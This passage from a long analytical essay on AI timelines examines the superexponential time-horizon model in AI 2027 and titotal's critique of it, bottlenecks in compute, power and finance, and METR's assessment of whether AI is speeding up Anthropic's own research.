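*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a June 2025 essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, disputes the guess itself. Titotal thinks that an amateur could complete many week-long programming jobs by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. Models also learn from huge amounts of text, and the internet contains far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. On this view, longer tasks could become harder for AI to learn, and r could be above 1 for part of the range.

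To make his intuition more precise, Lifland later estimated how difficult various doublings would be relative to one another, without looking at what his answers implied for r. His estimates suggested that the acceleration would become substantial only for tasks lasting weeks to months, because longer projects depend more on planning and correcting errors. A constant r therefore gave too much acceleration at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no equally simple formula that fit his estimates better.

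This makes the second argument more useful than the first, since it can be used to predict the task lengths at which growth should speed up. If Lifland is right, METR's doubling time should fall clearly as the best models move from tasks of a few days to tasks of a few months. Results on tasks that take minutes or hours are weak evidence for or against this. But the prediction is based on one programmer's impression of his own work, and different things may be difficult for models.

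The forecast also cited the faster growth since 2024, but the forecasters now give this little weight. Kokotajlo pointed out that progress on other benchmarks sped up too, including ones where there is no reason to expect infinite values, and that companies had expanded reinforcement learning at a pace they could not maintain. He still considered it possible, though unlikely, that the change was the "ominous uptick" that theory predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite.

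### What titotal found in the model

titotal's critique covers the forecast's code as well as its reasoning. The superexponential version of the forecast started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. The simulations varied many other numbers but always used the same r, and the supplement did not explain the choice. Lifland told AXRP that 0.9 had simply seemed roughly reasonable.

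The formula T/(1 − r) does not include the starting horizon, so a model with a horizon of one nanosecond would become infinitely capable on the same date as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

Lifland and his colleagues replied late in 2025 that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the doubling time depends on how capable the models already are. From one millisecond to 15 minutes is about 20 doublings. If each takes 90% as long as the one before, and the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the first must take about three years. The infinite horizon then arrives 26 years later than in the original forecast. This answers the objection, but it also means that r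 applies to the whole history of the trend, so forecasters can test it against past data.

Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon doubled 14.4 times in 84 months. If r had been 0.9 throughout, the doubling time would have fallen from 10.8 months to 2.4. If r had been 0.95, it would have fallen from 8 months to 3.8, closer to METR's November figure of 3.6. An infinite horizon is six years away at r = 0.95, compared with three at r = 0.9. A single jump to a faster exponential in 2024 would also explain the figures. The test is rough because it uses only two models and assumes steady growth in effective compute, and the forecasters give little weight to models as old as GPT-2.

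The median superexponential curve missed METR's historical data badly, and the full forecast fitted it even less well because it also included a speed-up from AI systems helping with AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that research in 2022 had gone at 0.6 times its speed without AI. AI assistance is unlikely to have slowed research that much before it was widely used.

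The essay then fits two accelerating curves to METR's data. Each has three adjustable constants, and they fit the past data almost equally well. With r at about 0.92, the *AI 2027* formula gives an infinite horizon by 2030. The other curve accelerates more slowly and gives a horizon of only a few months by then. To show how much depends on the choice of curve, titotal also lists six possible futures without endorsing any. The table shows when each would reach the 80% horizons that two of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

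| Curve | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, one forecaster's median settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slowly accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

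Three of the six curves already look wrong. Naam puts the best 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, about a tenth of 1.5 working months, so the two steepest curves were far too high. His estimate is also well above the 10-hour ceiling that titotal arbitrarily chose for the third. The other three curves reach a 1.5-month horizon between 2027 and 2031.

### What the forecasters conceded and changed

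Lifland and his colleagues accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The clearest mistake was a programming error in the multiplier for how much AI assistance speeds up research, which rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The model interpolated geometrically between these values, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1 this way, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. With the correction, the multiplier cannot fall below 1 in the past, and the median date for a superhuman coder is nine months later.

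After the correction, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better. The forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, because they had not checked the fit before publishing.

They also dropped one of their original arguments. The supplement had said that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and counted this as evidence for superexponential growth. But if a company finishes two models 12 months apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart. A chart of release dates then makes progress look faster than it was. As titotal pointed out, the shorter delays are a reason to discount the recent speed-up.

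Another correction concerned the graph that had spread most widely online. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the forecasting model used 10%. The curve was a simplified illustration rather than the model's output, and it contained an error of its own. The forecasters apologised for it but maintained that it had understated their case, because the model's typical path rose more slowly in 2025 than the published curve did. New AI systems that kept up with the published curve were therefore ahead of the forecasting model's typical path.

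They moved further from titotal on the central question of superexponential growth. They agreed that their original reasoning about it was underdeveloped, but after more work they concluded that 45% had been too low. The new model treats r as uncertain, with a median of 0.92, and lets users choose an exponential or slower curve instead. They also defended rough models, arguing that people who choose a career or a degree already make assumptions about when AI will transform work, and that an explicit model at least lets others find the mistakes. titotal thinks people should instead look for plans that would work under almost any forecast.

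The exchange improved the model but did not settle the value of r. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that his belief in eventual superexponential growth does not depend much on past data, although he gives some weight to fitting it, so a few years of steady exponential growth would do little to change his mind. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend they can agree will continue.

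The length of the first doubling matters as well as r, and forecasters can measure it more directly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. With r = 0.92 and steady growth in effective compute, going from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the time to an infinite horizon from 69 months to 50. By the summer, the group had added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, partly because people disagreed so strongly about whether time horizons would grow superexponentially. These methods used AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

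### Earlier curves that reached infinity

Forecasters have fitted curves of this kind to human history too. In *Doomsday* (1960), published in the journal *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bracket reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. Because the exponent is close to 1, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

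Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits, so its percentage growth rate rises with its size. By contrast, animal populations competing for a fixed supply of food grow more slowly as they get larger. The economist Michael Kremer developed a related model in 1993, based on the growth of technology. In such models, more people produce more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and growth keeps accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that Kremer found population growth had been roughly proportional to population size over the last million years.

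That feedback broke down soon after the 1960 paper appeared. The world's population growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, as people in richer and better-educated societies had fewer children. Yet the forecast continued to look good for decades. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion, and the real population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. For 2020, the formula gives 27 billion, more than three times the real number. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

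Anyone who compared only population size with the formula would have noticed its failure about 30 years after growth began to slow. The growth rate was a much earlier sign. For time horizons, the equivalent sign would be a doubling time that stops shrinking, even while the horizon is still on or above the predicted curve.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied a more careful version of the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Roodman used estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, so the model produced a range of possible futures. In the median case, output became infinite in 2047. Growth in recent decades already fitted the model poorly, since the world economy grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it has since.

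Roodman took the projection of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and might surge or collapse instead of growing steadily. He did not expect output to become infinite. He thought that if the long historical pattern resumed, AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, which would be large but finite.

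## Can the inputs behind the growth keep growing?

The trend in a chart of time horizons against release dates depends on how quickly developers increase the inputs to their models, mainly computing power (compute) and better algorithms, and on how much those inputs improve capability. The trend can bend if either changes.

Effective compute combines computing power and algorithms in a single number. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon requires m times as much effective compute. Then

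doublings of the horizon per year = log(yearly growth factor of effective compute) / log m

If m is 4, the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows fourfold. When effective compute grows 16-fold a year, the horizon therefore doubles twice a year. If growth slows to fourfold a year, compute doubles twice a year instead of four times, and the horizon doubles once instead of twice. A drop from 16-fold to eightfold growth would reduce the number of doublings per year by a quarter for both.

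Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it go three times as far. At that rate, effective compute grew about 3.8-fold per doubling of the time horizon when doublings took seven months, but it grows only about twofold per doubling at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months. Either each doubling has needed less effective compute since 2024, or effective compute has grown faster than estimated. A forecaster who extends the recent pace assumes both that the inputs will keep growing and that each doubling will continue to need this little compute.

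### Compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Developers used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs may be the first of these to reach a limit. Epoch AI estimates that they supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading models will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about threefold a year, unless developers trained on more chips at once.

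Companies also need compute for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more per watt. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

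OpenAI grew this fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. The world's stock tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at OpenAI's pace, which would give them about 80% within five years. The compute of newly sold chips has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than the stock. If the stock's growth slowed to that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years.

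After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly, since even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

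Chip factories may impose a tighter limit. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by a careers non-profit, notes that AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. After one more doubling, AI chip output would depend on how fast TSMC could build factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at full capacity, ASML might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year. It would then double less than a third as often as it would if it grew fourfold each year.

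### Power, construction and money

The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. 80,000 Hours calculates that if sales of AI chips continued at their current level, the chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would bring that to 40%. Companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI. They would have more trouble getting enough power plants built in time.

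Larger projects also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns before they commit ten times as much money, so these longer waits delay each new round of investment. On that estimate, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035, instead of in 2030 as the trend implied.

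That slowdown has not yet appeared. The forecast put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at 2.2-fold a year, but the company committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The forecast also placed Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as much as today's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. There may still be a pause before then, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

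Money has become a more visible constraint. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that infrastructure spending at five large technology companies was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Most of the companies had already begun raising outside money, including $85 billion in new equity at Alphabet.

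AI developers also borrow against future revenue. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease, and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of it. The main part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected debt pays 8.5%. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But these lenders are relying on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn, so a bad year for AI sales could make further expansion much harder to finance.

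If spending stopped growing, new chips would still improve. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so the compute of newly sold chips would double a little less than half as often as it does now.

### Data and algorithms

Developers once feared that they would run out of text for pretraining, but reasoning models can produce training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely removes the data bottleneck. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. For business strategy or writing, useful feedback takes more time and compute to collect, so a shortage of data could slow progress on some kinds of work long before others.

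Algorithmic progress is the hardest input to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of three- to sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from time horizons, but with a 95% interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. Multiplying the inputs together carries that uncertainty into the result.

New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing quickly until the end of the decade and then probably slow, unless AI systems can replace researchers by then. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so progress in algorithms depends on the supply of chips.

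### What a compute slowdown would do

The model by Whitfill and colleagues makes that tie explicit. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A · C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

growth rate of A = k · E^λ / A^b

Here E is the compute used for experiments, and k, λ and b are positive constants. Dividing by A^b accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at a constant. A^b must then grow as fast as E^λ, so A grows at λ/b times the rate of E. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore halves the rate of algorithmic progress, after a delay of some months. If the growth of training and experimental compute slows by the same proportion, the horizon's growth slows by that proportion too.

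This result depends on the strong assumption that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI researchers. The model also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, and that each doubling of the horizon keeps requiring the same multiple of effective compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

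Whitfill and colleagues tested the last assumption on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic axes, straight lines with a single shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and for 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. Tenfold more compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

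At the relation's slope, a horizon that grows tenfold a year would need about 160 times more effective compute every year. But the relation may not describe recent models, because neither family consists of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning has probably greatly reduced the compute needed for each doubling of the horizon on METR's tasks.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Compared with the simple trend, a one-month horizon arrives four years later at 50% success, in 2033 instead of 2029, and seven years later at 80% success. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates, because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. The largest models in the test also gained slightly less from extra compute. Including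 that effect in the forecast increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The table applies the same proportional rule to the recent pace METR measured. It assumes that the current doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to fourfold compute growth, and that algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for the horizon to grow tenfold |
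|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 2.5 times | 5.4 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 times | 7.2 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 12.3 months | 3.4 years |

Even the last row is exponential growth, but dates taken from the first row would be years too early.

Joel Becker, one of the model's three authors, has since put less weight on the delays. In the blog post *Straight lines on graphs*, written as joelbkr, Becker expects "remarkable capability milestones" before a compute slowdown has time to matter. The arithmetic supports this for METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, less than four doublings short of a working month. At the recent pace, models would reach a horizon of a working month in spring 2027 and a working year in spring 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins.

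Becker also thinks the model may underestimate progress, because some algorithmic advances need little compute and AI labour could add greatly to research. But he doubts that the faster pace since 2024 applies to all work. Pretraining improves models at almost everything, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves them at the tasks a company chooses to train on. General ability might double about every six months, and programming ability faster. A slower trend would reach fewer milestones before 2028, so a compute slowdown would delay more of them.

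### Will new methods replace exhausted ones?

80,000 Hours expects compute and research effort to keep growing quickly until at least 2028 and to hit serious bottlenecks around 2030. If both then slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. On this view, either AI becomes capable enough by about 2028–2032 to pay for and help with its own improvement, or progress slows.

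A common reply is that forecasters have seen limits approaching before. In 2024, when many people thought larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, developers found that they could train models to reason. OpenAI's o1 scored about 70% on a test of PhD-level science questions, on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. According to 80,000 Hours, a new source of progress has appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. When a method brings diminishing returns, researchers start looking for another.

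This record is good evidence against forecasts that treat the limits of one method as the limits of AI. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue through a shortage of inputs, because every recent replacement method arrived while compute and research staff were growing rapidly. 80,000 Hours makes its expectation conditional on that growth. The compute used for reasoning training could also grow faster than total compute at first, because it started as a tiny share, but it now makes up most training compute. A new method could repeat the pattern if it also started small, but nobody can plan when it will be discovered. The stacked S-curves of Ge and colleagues leave the same question open.

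### Forecasting from the difficulty of the task

All these forecasts start from what AI can already do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that this approach predicts the pace of progress fairly well on tasks that models can already do to some degree, but badly on tasks they cannot do at all. For those, Erdil would estimate how hard the task is and what resources it requires, using the human brain as a guide.

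Some past assessments of AI missed abilities that it later gained. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to handle only work for which a programmer could write explicit rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, did not include programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu counted savings on tasks that existing systems could plausibly take over but left out abilities that future systems might gain.

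Erdil's alternative starts with the brain, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the billion seconds before a person turns 30. The largest AI training runs passed that total around 2023. Developers also have enough data for most tasks, but they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, and AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. If finding the algorithm is equally likely to require any power of ten from 10^30 to 10^45, a thousandfold increase in total compute by 2030 would cover three of the 15 powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but argues that the true chance is significantly higher, since developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

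The method's main advantage over extending a curve is that forecasters can use it to anticipate abilities that do not yet show up on any benchmark. It is much less useful for predicting dates. The 20% depends on spreading the probability evenly over 15 powers of ten, and there is little evidence for that or any other spread. It also depends on extrapolating the growth of compute to get the thousandfold increase. If the bottlenecks limited the increase to a hundredfold, the chance would fall from 20% to 13%. This way of thinking does not always lead to early dates, either. Erdil later argued that transformative AI is probably decades away, and 80,000 Hours calls his argument probably the most influential case against its early arrival.

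## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If growth in compute slows, AI progress will slow too unless something else makes up for it. The most likely candidate is AI itself, since better models could do more of the research, and faster research could produce better models. This feedback loop would explain why a curve should steepen, which curve fitting can't do. In the AI Futures model, for example, the ratio r by which successive doubling times shrink is largely a guess. Forecasters who knew the strength of the loop could calculate how quickly doubling times should shrink, if at all.

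### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Tom Davidson studies how AI could automate AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better models do more research work, so the company has more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More effort produces better models.

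A simple formula gives the condition for the loop to accelerate. Let A be the efficiency of a company's algorithms, and hold its staff and compute fixed. Suppose that doubling A multiplies research labour by 2^s, and that doubling labour multiplies total effort by 2^a. New ideas also become harder to find, so after each doubling of A, the company needs 2^b times as much effort to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. Then, with k a constant,

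growth rate of A = k · A^(s·a − b)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if s · a is greater than b, and more time if s · a is smaller. In the table, a and b are both 0.5, the first doubling takes a year, and the two companies differ only in s.

| | Loop accelerates (s = 1.5) | Loop fades (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour after A doubles | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Total research effort after A doubles | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
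| Effort needed for the same growth rate | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Months for the first four doublings | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 |

AI contributes to research at both companies. At the second, it makes progress faster than it would be without AI, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Real companies also add staff and compute, which can keep growth steady even when AI's contribution to its own development is too weak to do so alone. Evidence that AI has sped up research is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

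### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

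METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

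When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which could exaggerate the change since then, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

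Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but not why.

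METR also disclosed problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. Anthropic's public report in August called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

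Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two, which applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed from current ones. The filing therefore adds little evidence about how fast progress has been so far.

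### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Genewein and colleagues, for example, estimate that each year training compute contributes roughly 1.9 doublings of effective compute and algorithms 1.6, for a total of 3.5. To raise that total to seven, algorithms would have to contribute 5.1, more than three times as many as before. Cotra's range for the required speedup is two to three times.

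Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to maintain its new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that labour must increase about tenfold, meaning that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This is much harder to achieve than hiring ten times as many people.

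Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, because open-source developers in an early-2025 METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

By 2026, METR was having trouble running the same kind of trial because developers did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks for that reason. AI was likely to help most on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up.

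Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, instead estimates the speed-up from the amount of code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83 times

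The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a range of assumptions about how easily coding can replace other research work.

Kwa then uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 · (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, researchers working 2.83 times as fast would make research 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace of research, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's figures are higher mainly because they are for doubling total progress, including progress from training compute.

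The amount of code may overstate what researchers achieve, because people use AI to write code of little value that they would never have written by hand. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial also wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for tasks where they could use AI, though that estimate was very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, its useful code rose only 4.4-fold. With that figure, Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, gives a labour speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08, enough to make research 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. But AI probably helps researchers with more than coding, so the speed-up could also be larger than Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

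Estimates from the spring were lower still. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of four. If Greenblatt was about right, AI cannot explain most of the acceleration over the whole year since October 2025. Either its contribution must have grown very quickly in the second half, or something else must have started the acceleration.

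### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

nostalgebraist's finding that the ECI trends of OpenAI and Anthropic each steepened once suggests an explanation that does not depend on AI doing research. OpenAI's change came with its first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since their release in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

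In the sparse data available, Anthropic's change in late 2025 appears to follow the same pattern, with a sudden break between two nearly straight lines. nostalgebraist questions whether this second change needs a new explanation, since Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training a year later.

This would explain the size of Anthropic's speed-up by a cause that had already produced a similar one at OpenAI. It would also explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since OpenAI's models had already sped up within the comparison period. Cotra argues that a company needs ever more labour to sustain a faster pace, but OpenAI's line stayed roughly straight after it steepened in 2024, before AI could have helped researchers much. A faster pace can evidently last for a while without AI speeding up research, at least while a company is rapidly expanding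 reinforcement learning.

METR's staff had seen Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and training compute, so they were better placed than outsiders to notice a late start. They still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though they thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra takes this to mean that a mixture of causes may have started the faster pace, but AI is the main reason it has continued. Reasoning training could be part of that mixture.

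People at Anthropic do not all agree about the cause either. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that one researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. Two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

### Was it a single jump?

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one unusually good model. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Mythos Preview's AECI score about eight points above Opus 4.6's, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months.

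One such model can greatly change an estimated trend. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it changed at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4-point rate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

Todd considered four explanations in the spring. First, the result might have been a fluke or Anthropic catching up, since it had been behind on the ECI. Second, the company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and so was perhaps five times as large. Third, the model might have learned general skills that help with many long tasks. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible. An unusually large training run delivers gains sooner than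 they would otherwise have come, but a company cannot keep enlarging its runs by that much.

Later models provide a test. If Mythos had been a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about eight points over the next six months, compared with about 14 at a rate of 28.8 points a year.

METR was able to include models that Anthropic had not released in this test. Mowshowitz says that one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a one-time jump with no change in the slope, but that the internal models' scores rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's finding about training compute is also evidence that larger training runs did not cause the faster trend.

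A jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope, and found that a new slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data well. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the model. dprkay also points out that METR's statement about training compute might refer only to the slope, so Mythos could have been an unusually large run.

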